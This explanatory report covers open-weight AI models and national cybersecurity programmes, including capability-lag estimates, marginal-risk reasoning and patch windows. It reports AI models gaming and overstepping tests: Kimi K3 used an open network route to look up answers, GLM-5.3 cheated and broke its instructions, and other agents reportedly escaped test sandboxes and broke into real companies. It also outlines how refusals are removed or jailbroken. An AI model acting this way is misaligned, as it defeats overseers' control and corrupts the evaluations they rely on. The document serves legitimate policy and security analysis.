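# Open-weight AI developers and national cybersecurity programmes

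## Open weights, software flaws and why governments became involved

Open-weight AI developers are companies and projects that publish their models as files that anyone with enough computing power can download, change and run. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China are well-known examples. National cybersecurity programmes are government efforts to help find and repair flaws in the software that banks, hospitals and power grids run on. The two had little to do with each other until 2026, when AI models became able to find thousands of such flaws and governments began asking the developers of those models to help repair them.

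Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse the White House launched on 14 July 2026, lets AI companies, security firms and operators of critical infrastructure pool what they know about software flaws. Engineers from industry and government then check the reports, rank them and fix what they can, as the CNN reporter Gold describes in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*. Participants have to keep the pooled information secret, because a list of unrepaired flaws is as useful to an attacker as to a defender. Some AI companies have also staged access to their strongest models, delaying general release so that chosen partners could repair their own software first. By July, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, the administration itself was deciding which companies got new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

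Both practices assume that the developer controls who gets what, and when. Yet Sean Cairncross, the White House Cyber Director, said the arrangement includes developers of open-source AI models, according to the Reuters report *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*. He did not name them, but Reuters listed Nvidia, Meta and the start-up Reflection as American companies that offer open models. A developer that publishes a model gives banks and their attackers access at the same time, so it is unclear what that developer could contribute to a scheme based on secrets and early access, or how far the other members could rely on it.

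The remark may also mean less than it seems to. The White House's launch statement (2026) refers to "open-source software partners" but does not mention open AI models. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* reports that a senior official told reporters closed models, including Anthropic's Mythos, would do the searching. Open-source software and open AI models are different things, and conflating them causes a good deal of confusion in this debate.

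### Models, weights and the software they search

The weights of a model are the numbers it learns in training. They are stored in files, and anyone who has the files can run the model if they also have the hardware. Some models are far too large for a laptop. Moonshot describes its Kimi K3.1 Pro as a model of the 3-trillion-parameter class, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), and parameters are roughly the same as weights.

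With a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude or the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, the files stay with the developer or a cloud company it has licensed. The customer sends text and gets text back.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's models are the usual examples. The training data and code may stay private. As Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, users can put the model to any purpose, including cyberattacks. They do not need their own machines, because any company with servers can sell access. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* lists Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller specialists among the firms that can do so.

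In the strict sense used by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, an open-source AI model is published with its training data and code as well as its weights, which allows others to build something similar. OLMo, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, is one of the few that qualify. Most officials and journalists call any model with downloadable weights "open source", and Cairncross probably used the term that way too.

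An open developer publishes the weights of its models, though "open" describes a model better than a company. Alibaba's Qwen series is among the most downloaded open-weight families in the world, but Alibaba unveiled the latest edition of its flagship without releasing the weights, as the Bloomberg reporters Ding and Anderson note in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

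Open-source software, which predates open-weight AI models, is software whose source code anyone may read, use, change and share. One example is the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on many servers. Volunteers often maintain such programs without the money or time to secure them. Commercial products also contain open-source code, and few of their makers document which code they use, so a single flaw can turn up in products nobody thought to check. In 2021 a bug in Log4j, a small logging tool, left hundreds of millions of devices open to attack, and government and industry spent months finding the affected products.

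A model can search open-source software whether or not its own weights are public. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that Mythos, a closed model, had found 6,202 serious vulnerabilities in open-source software by early June 2026, by Anthropic's own count. Gold Eagle could therefore work with open-source maintainers every day without ever dealing with an open-weight developer.

### One flaw from discovery to reboot

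A vulnerability is a software flaw that someone can abuse, and an exploit is a working method of abusing it. A vulnerability is called a zero-day while the software's maintainers do not know about it, because they have had no days to repair it.

A flaw listed in the public catalogue of known flaws as CVE-2026-98432 entered Linux with version 4.4 in January 2016 and stayed there for more than ten years, according to IlSoftware.it's *Falla critica CVE-2026-98432 in Linux* (2026). A computer's first message asking a server to open a connection can include rarely used extra fields. The kernel stored those fields in memory that it could release while another processor core was still reading it. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), an attacker who gets their own data into the released memory in time can influence what the kernel does next. The attacker needs no password and can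 keep trying, because a badly timed attempt only breaks the connection.

Xinyang Ge of Anthropic reported the error. If an attacker had found it at any point in the previous decade, they could have written an exploit before any defender knew the error existed.

In coordinated disclosure, the finder of a flaw first reports it privately to the maintainers. Everyone who knows about it keeps quiet for an agreed period, called the embargo, while the maintainers write a repair and the companies that ship the software prepare their own versions of it. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-14WRNADB · torvalds/linux* is an unusually complete public log for one such flaw, in Linux's file-sharing server. Anthropic wrote to the maintainers on 5 March 2026, the repair entered the kernel on 18 March, and the patch came out on 22 March. In May, Anthropic committed to a hash of its record of the finding, a string of characters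 that reveals nothing about the record's contents but lets outsiders check later that nobody has altered it. Anthropic did not release its own description of the flaw until 20 July.

Embargoes have no legal force and are sometimes broken. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) described two such cases from a single week in October. Details of a flaw nicknamed php2shell reached the discussion site Hacker News a day early. According to the security company Akamai, a researcher then published a reconstruction before a patch existed, and attackers began trying to exploit the flaw before most administrators had heard of it. Also that week, a batch of Linux kernel bugs went to the public mailing list instead of the private one.

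A patch can also reveal the flaw it fixes. Open-source projects work in public, so anyone can read a patch once it enters the code, and a skilled reader can work back from the change to the error. AMI, which makes the firmware that starts computers, published a fix for a network-boot flaw in September 2026, although disclosure was supposed to wait until January. The project that maintains the code then had little choice but to issue its advisory early. The four-line fix for CVE-2026-98432 was public from 5 October, and the catalogue entry followed on 15 October, according to the dates in TecAdmin's *CVE-2026-98432*.

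Most organisations that use Linux run a distribution such as Ubuntu or Red Hat, whose makers must build each repair into their own versions. On 27 October, before those two had done so, Anthropic announced that an unreleased Claude model had written a working exploit that took full control of certain servers across the network. The attack needed 48 minutes to extract a first useful memory address and another five to finish, according to IT-Administrator's *Kernel-Lücke*. Red Hat had patched kernels available from 1 November. Canonical, which makes Ubuntu, announced on 2 November that corrected kernels for several versions were in its testing repository, and by 20 November it listed those versions as fixed. For about four weeks, anyone could study the repair while many administrators had no corrected kernel to install. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins counted some 2.1 million servers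 reachable through the network feature that Anthropic's exploit used, and saw scanning that looked like a search for this bug.

The case is good evidence of delay but does not show that the flaw caused damage, since no one has reported that the hunters succeeded. TecAdmin knew of no public exploit by 23 November, Anthropic had kept its own exploit private, and Amazon's cloud division had no evidence of attacks. Hackaday suggests that the flaw may be harder to exploit than its severity score of 9.8 out of 10 implies.

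A patch takes effect only after someone installs it, and a kernel patch also requires a restart. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, found that 45 percent of the IT service providers it surveyed took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026). Attackers can turn a newly disclosed flaw into a working attack within days, sometimes within minutes. The patch window is the time defenders have to fix flaws before attackers with comparable models can find or exploit them.

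### Why the numbers drew governments in

That single flaw occupied kernel developers, several distributions and the administrators of millions of servers for weeks. According to Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026), by 2 November the company had reported 5,087 findings produced by a model to maintainers, who had acknowledged 3,635 and repaired 629, about one in eight of those reported. Some of the rest will be false alarms, because Anthropic sent more than half of the reports without outside review. But outside firms confirmed 94 percent of the findings they checked, so most of the backlog is probably real.

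OpenAI got similar results in October, when it ran an unreleased model over the Linux kernel for ten days and obtained 948 working exploits, each of which gives an ordinary user account full control of the machine. This cost about $1.2 million, or roughly $1,279 per exploit, while a well-known hacking contest has historically paid $20,000 for one. Finding flaws has become cheap, but repairing them still takes people. A government can at least stop five companies from scanning for and reporting the same bug, and it can tell overworked maintainers which repair the power grid needs first.

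Governments also care about who holds a cyber-capable model, meaning one that can find or exploit software flaws well enough to matter to attackers and defenders. The need for expertise limits the number of attackers less than it used to. Anthropic reports that some of its engineers, who had no formal security training, asked Mythos Preview one evening to look for ways to take over a machine remotely and had a complete exploit the next morning.

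Under vetted access, a developer gives a model, or its full cyber abilities, only to users who have been checked and approved. This gives defenders a head start, whose length depends on the capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching some level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. Once several capable models are free to download, one more release may change little. The relevant measure is its marginal risk, meaning what it adds to what attackers could already do with other tools. Open releases also help defenders. Moonshot argues that open-weight models help more organisations to inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention.

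### What a closed provider can control

A company that runs its model as a service has three safeguards against misuse by customers. The first is refusal. The developer trains the model to turn down certain requests, such as one to write an exploit for somebody else's server. Customers can sometimes get round this with clever wording, which is called a jailbreak.

Providers also run classifiers, separate programs that screen requests, and often answers, and block those that look like preparation for an attack. A classifier can catch a request that the model would have answered. Finally, providers monitor what each customer asks over days or weeks, because an attack may consist of many questions that look harmless individually. They can close the account if they find one.

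Refusals are trained into a model's weights, so a published model includes them, but anyone who downloads it can train it further until it stops refusing. Classifiers and account monitoring depend on someone running the service. An open developer can publish a classifier with its model, but users can leave it off, and a model on a private server has no accounts to monitor. A cloud company that hosts an open-weight model could add both safeguards for its own customers, but a customer who objects can run the same model elsewhere.

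Vetted access depends on the same controls. The provider checks who a customer is, then relaxes the refusals and classifiers for that account alone, and it can reverse the decision the next day. A developer that releases open weights has to make these choices before publication, and for all users.

### The events of 2026 in order

- April: Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted it to selected organisations for defensive work.
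- 2 June: President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a clearinghouse and, as a separate matter, for voluntary government access before release to "covered frontier models", those whose cyber abilities pass a classified threshold, as National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* explains.
- July: Gold Eagle opened, Moonshot released its open-weight model Kimi K3, and agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the site where many open developers publish their weights.
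- 4 August: the US administration reportedly exempted open-weight models from its testing.
- 16 October: China's Ministry of Commerce published a draft that would restrict or ban the export of 40 technologies, AI tools for cyberattack among them, according to Infobae's *Alibaba, Tencent y Moonshot AI quitaron a sus nuevos modelos de IA* (2026).
- From late October: Chinese developers began holding back either cyber abilities, as Moonshot and Tencent did, or the weights themselves, as Alibaba did.

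## How well open-weight models find and exploit software flaws

By late 2026, when Moonshot and Tencent began to hold back their models' cyber abilities, the best open-weight models could get part or all of the way from a known flaw to a working exploit, and one had taken over a small simulated company network without help. By most estimates, they were four to seven months behind closed models. There is much less evidence that an open-weight model can find an unknown flaw in a large body of real code, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's models did in Linux.

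The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government bodies, have published much of the testing. In most of their cyber tests, the model works as an agent, which means it can run commands on a computer and use the results to choose its next step.

### From source code to a captured network

A search for flaws starts with choosing which code to read. The Linux kernel, for example, has millions of lines of code, and most of them never handle input from outsiders. The model, or the person running it, has to pick out the parts that do. Benchmarks seldom measure this choice, because test writers need to know the right answer in advance, and the easiest way to ensure that is to give the model a program with a known flaw.

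The model then proposes a flaw by identifying an assumption in the code that might fail. For the Linux flaw CVE-2026-98432, it would have proposed that the kernel can release a piece of memory too soon. Proposals are easy to produce, and many are wrong. A test in which a model has to identify what is wrong with a flawed passage does not measure how often it would report the same flaw in sound code.

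To confirm a proposed flaw, the model builds the program, runs it on an input that should trigger the flaw, and checks the result. A crash is good evidence and gives the maintainers something they can reproduce.

Exploiting a flaw takes more work than causing a crash, which only stops the program. The attacker has to read and write memory that should be out of reach, then redirect the program, and finally make it run code of the attacker's choosing (arbitrary code execution). ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, records how far a model gets through these steps. It uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, and awards credit for 16 markers of progress. The lowest markers only require the model to reach the flawed code or crash the program.

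CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) explains that the model receives both the vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that repairs it, so somebody else has already chosen the code and found the flaw. A high score suggests that an attacker could use the model to turn a new patch into an attack, but it is weaker evidence that the model could discover a zero-day.

Chaining means using each compromised machine to reach the next until the attacker controls something valuable. Testers measure it on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a company network of about 20 machines with a 32-step attack path, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to complete. The model starts with access to the network, the designers have built in a path for it to find, nobody is defending, and the model isn't penalised for setting off alarms.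 The steps get longer and more specialised towards the end, as TechInformed points out, so a model that reaches step 16 has done less than half the work.

### AISI's estimate of the lag

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, published in July 2026, was the institute's first public estimate of the capability lag. It covers two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. AISI gave open and closed models the same tests, matched each open model to the closed model with the most similar results, and counted the months between their release dates.

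One set of tests had 70 short tasks in areas such as exploiting vulnerabilities, taking apart compiled programs, attacking websites and breaking cryptography. AISI graded the tasks by the experience a person would need: 18 were for people with a technical background but little security knowledge, 25 for people with one to three years' experience in security, 19 for three to ten years, and 8 for ten years or more. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, gives the gap between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 as 4.3 months. V4-Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

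AISI also ran each model ten times on The Last Ones, with up to 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier.

The range of "4 to 7 months" combines GLM-5.2's results on two tests and is not a margin of error. The lower figure comes from the short tasks and the higher one from the simulated network. V4-Pro did worse on the network than Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that AISI did not count among the strongest closed models for cyber work. V4-Pro's lag on that test must therefore be more than seven months, so the published range fits the best open-weight model better than open-weight models in general.

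AISI treats the network result as the weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks. It is also hard to tell whether a stalled run means the model lacked the skill for that step or lost track of a long plan. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it probably slightly underestimated them. The lag is measured between release dates, so it excludes any time a company spent using its own model before release.

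The gap had been 6 to 10 months in AISI's unpublished tests of open models released between January and September 2025. It has probably narrowed, though the 2026 figure is based on two models. AISI warned against applying the result to abilities other than cyber. It also warned that the comparison covered closed models only up to February, and could not be used to predict whether open developers would match the large gains seen with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April.

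### Why a general estimate will not do

Other measurements support the first warning. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of general ability, on which the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. That gap matches AISI's lower number, but it isn't a measure of cyber ability alone. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that on Epoch's separate cyber index, GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

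By Epoch's figures, open models are further behind in cyber than they are overall. CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2. Its cyber ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, which was four months older, while its overall ability was closer to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. CAISI had earlier put DeepSeek's V4-Pro about eight months behind the frontier across a mixture of cyber, coding, science and mathematics, according to Signal and Syntax's *NIST says DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the frontier by about eight months* (2026). These estimates use different models and different tests, so they don't contradict each other. They show that a model's overall lag is not a reliable measure of its cyber lag, and could be either too long or too short.

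Lyptus Research, an AI safety group, measured the gap by task length. Working with ten professional security experts and 291 tasks, it estimated how long a task could take an expert before a model's success rate fell to half. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* puts open models about 5.7 months behind closed ones. Lyptus also found that the length of tasks leading models can manage has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. If both figures are right, the best open-weight model can handle offensive tasks about half as long as the best closed model can.

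### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI jointly tested it and published their results on 23 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports ExploitBench scores of 32 percent for K3 and 24 percent for GLM-5.2. CAISI had recorded 21.4 percent for GLM-5.2 two weeks earlier, so differences of two or three points on this benchmark mean little. The Decoder reports that the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent. They achieved arbitrary code execution on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while K3 achieved it on none.

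K3 did better on The Last Ones. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one run out of ten, while the two most capable closed models had done so in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

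These results are hard to convert into a time lag between open and closed models. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, and an open developer's model did the same within about three months. But K3 was far behind the same closed models at finishing an exploit. Ten runs is also a small sample, and with one success the true rate could be anything from under 1 percent to about 45 percent.

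*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, describes K3 as much more reliable than earlier open-weight models at attacks with many stages. GLM-5.2 had often completed the first stage or two of these attacks but had not solved any of the challenges. On a harder set called FrontierCyber, K3 did useful vulnerability research but produced no verified solutions. FrontierCyber is closer to real vulnerability discovery than ExploitBench is, so K3's failure there is a reason for caution in estimating what open models could find in real-world software.

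Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. The company held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because it considered the model highly capable at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In September, CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

Assessments differ on how close GLM-5.3 came to the best closed models. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, compare it to Mythos Preview because both can build complete exploits without human help. Epoch's estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag would put GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of early 2026, before Mythos Preview appeared. Both could be true, since a model can have the same ability as Mythos Preview but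 succeed much less often. But Epoch's figure is the better guide to overall capability because it comes from a scale that measures all models the same way.

By December, closed models had solved a harder AISI range, Zero Energy, which had stronger security controls and no planted route to the goal. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The range still had no human defenders. A configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI has not yet reported an open-weight model's result on Zero Energy.

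A lag measured in months can also mislead, because one model may fail every attempt at a task and the next succeed every time. An open-weight model six months behind may be slightly less capable in one half-year and unable to do the task at all in the next. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so a lag of four to seven months would bring an open-weight equivalent between January and April 2027, assuming other open developers do not follow Moonshot and Tencent in holding back cyber abilities.

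### The Kimi K3 test incident

Frontier Security, an American start-up, ran the tests that Kimi K3 reportedly broke out of. It set up the test system itself using Inspect, a free testing framework that Britain's AISI publishes. Several news outlets misleadingly reported in August that the model had broken out of a British government test. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) described the test environment as the British government's, and Ding and Anderson still attributed it to AISI in November.

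Frontier was testing K3 on defensive security tasks and meant to keep it offline, but the settings left a route to the internet open. K3 found the route and looked up the answers instead of solving the tasks (Ticong, 2026, *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*). It did not attack any outside system. AISI called Frontier's claims about its Inspect software "inaccurate and irresponsible" and said that users are responsible for configuring it, for which AISI provides guidance. Frontier acknowledged the leak but argued that K3's use of it suggested the model lacked internal restraints.

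Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, told Bloomberg that the lack of guardrails made K3 "a very good hacking model". The sandbox incident does not support that claim, because using a connection that someone left open takes little skill. *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had also left their test environments that summer and had gone on to break into real companies. Anyone could download K3, whereas the American models were unreleased or had reduced safeguards for the tests. That difference affects who can use K3 but not how capable it is.

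The incident matters more for the reliability of test scores, because a model that can look up the answers may score high without the ability that the test is supposed to measure. Frontier recommends that testers block network access by default and check what a model did as well as its final answer. A similar case involved GLM-5.3. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular saw the model succeed at multistage attacks but violate its instructions in separate evaluations. The AISI and CAISI figures for K3 come from different tests than Frontier's.

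### Whether small models can do the same work

GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are large models, and CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre chips that few individuals own. If much smaller open-weight models that run on one good desktop computer could find the same flaws as Mythos, restricting Mythos would achieve little, because attackers could already find those flaws at home for almost nothing.

The claim that a model can "find" flaws is ambiguous. It may mean that the model recognises a flaw in a short passage of code that someone has already selected, or that it locates the flaw in a whole codebase without being told where to look. Success at the first task is weak evidence of success at the second.

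Suppose a program has 20,000 functions, the small units into which programmers divide code, and 10 of them contain a serious flaw. A model catches nine in ten flawed functions and wrongly flags one in twenty sound ones. Tested on only the 10 flawed functions, the model scores 90 percent and looks as good as a far more expensive one. When it checks the whole program, it raises about 1,000 false alarms along with nine correct ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. For at least half the alarms to be real, it could wrongly flag no more than about one sound function in 2,200.

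Any comparison between a small model and Mythos should therefore include code without flaws, and preferably a whole program. Early users valued Mythos partly for its low rate of false alarms. Cloudflare's team rated it better than human testers in this respect, according to R&D World.

Simon Mattias Koser, a co-founder of the AI start-up Tzafon, told R&D World in June that a small model could not yet find vulnerabilities independently. He gave no measurements, and small models may have improved since, but the results for large open models support his view. K3 produced no verified solutions on FrontierCyber, so a much smaller model is unlikely to match Mythos on its own.

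Small models can still be useful to an attacker. False alarms are a problem only if checking them takes a lot of work. A program that automatically tests each alarm, or a larger model that reviews them, could throw out most of the thousand and keep the nine. An expert who already suspects one file only needs a model to recognise the flaw, and a small model may be good enough for that. In each case, other parts of the system would do the harder work.

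### Tools, budgets and operators

Every score so far measures a model together with the software around it, which engineers call a scaffold. The scaffold passes the model's commands to a computer, returns the output, stores notes when a task is too long for the model's memory and may prompt the model to continue if it stops early. CAISI reported lower scores than other testers on a well-known coding benchmark, and attributes the gap to differences in instructions, scaffolding and token budget. The wording of a question also affects scores. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower on mathematics when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai had supplied.

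The computing budget can matter as much as the choice of model. Lyptus first gave GPT-5.3-Codex two million tokens per task, and the model managed tasks that take an expert about 3.1 hours. With ten million tokens, the figure rose to 10.5 hours. At the rate of progress Lyptus estimates, a gain of that size would otherwise take about ten months, longer than most estimates of the lag between open-weight and closed models. An attacker with an open-weight model and plenty of computing power may therefore do better than a poorly funded one with the newest closed model.

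A larger token budget helps closed models as well as open ones, so it doesn't necessarily change how far open models lag behind. AISI checked this by repeating its comparison on a larger set of 96 tasks, with 50 million tokens per task, twenty times the original limit. Each open model still matched the same closed models as before.

Open models are also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could make about 70 with V4-Pro. Repeated runs help if the model sometimes succeeds, but not if every run stalls at the same step. If K3's true success rate were one in ten and the runs were independent, ten runs would give a 65 percent chance of at least one success, and 22 runs would give 90 percent. On a real network the first failures might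 alert the defenders, but someone looking for flaws in a downloaded program can keep trying for as long as the budget allows.

Operator skill is the least studied factor. AISI and CAISI mostly test a model working alone, which shows what it could do for an attacker with no expertise. An experienced attacker can choose a promising target, drop a bad lead early and take over when the model stalls. AISI acknowledged that human guidance could improve its Zero Energy results, but it did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

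Some evidence of that help comes from actual attacks. Ding and Anderson report that in October researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. This does not show how much of the work the model did. But a DeepSeek model was evidently useful to skilled hackers, even though DeepSeek's V4-Pro was the weaker of the two open models in AISI's study.

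## What changes when the weights are published

The hackers who used DeepSeek's model may have gained nothing from the publication of its weights, because a closed model, an older open one or ordinary hacking software might have served them just as well. The marginal risk of a release is the expected harm if the developer publishes the weights, minus the expected harm if it keeps them private and everything else stays the same. For a single attacker, this depends on how the new model compares with the best tool they already have. If the old tool is at least as good, the release adds no risk. The marginal risk of the whole release is the added harm from all attackers, minus the harm that defenders prevent with the same model.

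*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a procedure. The analyst specifies the attack they are worried about, then works out how large the risk and how good the defences would be without the open model. Next, they ask how much risk the release adds and how hard it would be to defend against that added risk. Finally, they state their assumptions and how unsure they are. The paper attributed much of the disagreement about open models to researchers covering different parts of this procedure. It also concluded that the research of the time could not establish how much open models added to the danger of cyberattacks.

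An earlier policy brief by some of the same researchers, summarised in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), allowed open models to be compared with either closed models or older technology, and the choice can determine the answer.

### One release, four baselines

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 alongside other models. On the 32-step network attack, K3 completed an average of 17 steps and the older open-weight GLM-5.2 completed 11, both well behind the leading closed models. The steps differ in difficulty, so the gap between the two scores is only a rough measure of what K3 added to existing open-weight capabilities.

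Compared with having no AI, K3 helped a novice a great deal, since a novice working alone would probably not have got past the first few steps. An expert could finish the whole attack without help, so K3 mainly saves them time. But this comparison measures what AI in general has done for attackers. GLM-5.2's weights were already on the internet when Moonshot released K3, so attackers would have had access to them even if K3 had stayed private.

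K3 gained six steps over GLM-5.2. This is the right comparison for an attacker who cannot get round the safeguards on closed models. Its weakness is that each release raises the baseline for the next. If five developers in turn each published a model six steps better than the last, each could say its own release had changed little, even though together they would have taken a novice from nothing to step 30 of 32.

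Published K3 can also be compared with a closed model that has working safeguards. Moonshot offered K3 as a service before it published the weights, so that service can serve as the baseline. Publication left the model's capabilities unchanged but ended Moonshot's power to refuse requests, monitor accounts and close them. That loss is large if Moonshot would have caught most attackers, and small if it barely screened its customers. An attacker whom every closed provider turns away has to use GLM-5.2 instead, so for them K3 again adds six steps. K3 adds less if a stronger closed model answers some of their more innocent-looking questions.

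An attacker who has stolen access to a leading closed model, or found a reliable jailbreak for one, already has a stronger tool than K3. Anthropic describes a case in which Mythos Preview combined four vulnerabilities into one browser exploit, while K3 completed none of the browser exploits in ExploitBench. K3 could still offer this attacker privacy, a lower price and permanent access. The provider of a closed model can end the attacker's access by closing the stolen account or fixing the weakness in its safeguards.

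Some attackers combine open and closed products. Deepwatch, a security company, describes suspected Chinese state operators who used DeepSeek's V4-Pro for reasoning and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to carry out commands. If such a group lost the open model, it would have to replace one part of its system.

Which of the four baselines is right depends on the tools an attacker already has. Publication is probably most useful to moderately skilled attackers who can afford the computing power but cannot get past a closed provider's checks. It is least useful to a state that already has its own experts or access to something better. The total effect depends on how many attackers of each kind there are, which is much harder to measure than a model's test score.

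### What the developer gives up

After a developer takes down its model's download page, people still have the copies they downloaded. The same problem recently arose with ARTEX, a free program that directs AI agents in attacks. Its developer withdrew the code in October because of misuse, but copies and a commercial edition still circulate, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. Model weights are larger files, but anyone with enough storage can keep and share them in the same way.

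Because published weights can't be recalled, a test before release is also less informative than it looks. In Lyptus's tests, a larger token budget alone more than tripled the length of the tasks that one closed model could manage, and somebody may find a similar improvement for an open-weight model a year after its release. If a model turned out to be more dangerous than expected, a closed provider could tighten its classifiers the same day, while an open developer could publish a safer version that attackers would have no reason to switch to.

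Old weights lose some of their value. Once defenders have searched a program with better models and fixed the flaws they found, an older model is unlikely to find many new ones. But it remains useful for exploiting known flaws as long as somebody runs the unpatched version, which can be years.

Refusals are easier to remove from a model than abilities, because the extra training that removes them is usually a small fraction of the original training. Removing refusals probably matters more for exploiting flaws than for finding them. A maintainer and an attacker may make the same request when they want a model to look for memory errors in a file, so a provider that wants to help defenders has to answer many such requests. A request for a working exploit against a named server is easier to recognise and refuse.

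The loss of monitoring matters most when attackers search for new flaws. Running a model over downloaded source code does not touch another person's computer, so there is no victim to notice the search, and the model's provider may be the only outsider who could detect it. If the model runs on the attacker's own machine, no outsider can. An attack on a live system leaves more traces. For example, Hackaday reports that the apparent scanning for the Linux flaw CVE-2026-98432 came from Russian VPNs and from home internet connections that somebody was using as relays.

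Running a model locally also hides its use from investigators. Police can ask a provider for a customer's account records, but a private server has no such records unless its owner chooses to keep them. Ding and Anderson report that hackers like open-weight systems because they can run them locally and configure their settings. The largest models need data-centre hardware, which many attackers would have to rent, leaving a payment record with the cloud company but not necessarily a log of their prompts.

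An attacker needs less capability from a model to exploit a known flaw than to find a new one. The public catalogue describes the known flaw, and sometimes a researcher has already published code that triggers it. Irreversibility and the loss of refusals matter most for known flaws, because a moderately capable model that never refuses can be used against unpatched systems for as long as they exist. Secrecy matters more for new flaws, but so does raw ability, where open-weight models have been weakest.

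### Working out the patch window

Suppose a restricted closed model finds a flaw on day 0 and the maintainers publish a patch on day 90. If an open-weight model of the same ability appears four months after day 0, administrators have had 30 days to install the patch. If it takes seven months, they have had 120. In general:

patch window = capability lag − time from discovery to patch

The range of four to seven months is AISI's estimate for GLM-5.2. The rest of the example depends on these assumptions:

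- The closed model finds the flaw on the day of its own release, when AISI's lag starts. A flaw found two months later has two months less. A developer that searches before release gains time instead.
- The patch takes 90 days. This is an illustration, and real cases vary a lot. The flaw in Linux's file-sharing server went from Anthropic's report to a patch in 17 days.
- Somebody points the open-weight model at the right code on the day it appears, and it finds the flaw at once. This is pessimistic.
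- Nobody finds the flaw earlier by another route, and the patch does not give it away. This is optimistic.

In ENISA's survey, 45 percent of IT service providers took more than three months to patch critical systems, so thirty days is far too short for them. Zorz (2026) points out in *EU cyber scores look healthy* that such companies run systems for others, so one slow provider exposes all the customers that depend on it. Of the providers surveyed, 43 percent had gone a year without a cybersecurity assessment.

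The lag would have to be six months to give administrators three months to patch after a 90-day repair. If it were shorter and these providers patched at their usual speed, at least 45 percent of them would still be vulnerable when the open-weight model was released. The share would be lower with a seven-month lag, but we can't tell from the survey figure by how much, because "more than three months" could mean four months or twelve.

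Other sectors may do better or worse. A separate ENISA review (2026) rated banking, electricity and telecommunications the most mature critical sectors. According to it-daily, however, public administrations also often take more than three months to patch.

The next table varies the lag and the repair time, counting 30 days to a month. The row for 150 days adds a 60-day queue to the original 90 days. A project would have a queue that long if it had 300 earlier reports to deal with and repaired five a day.

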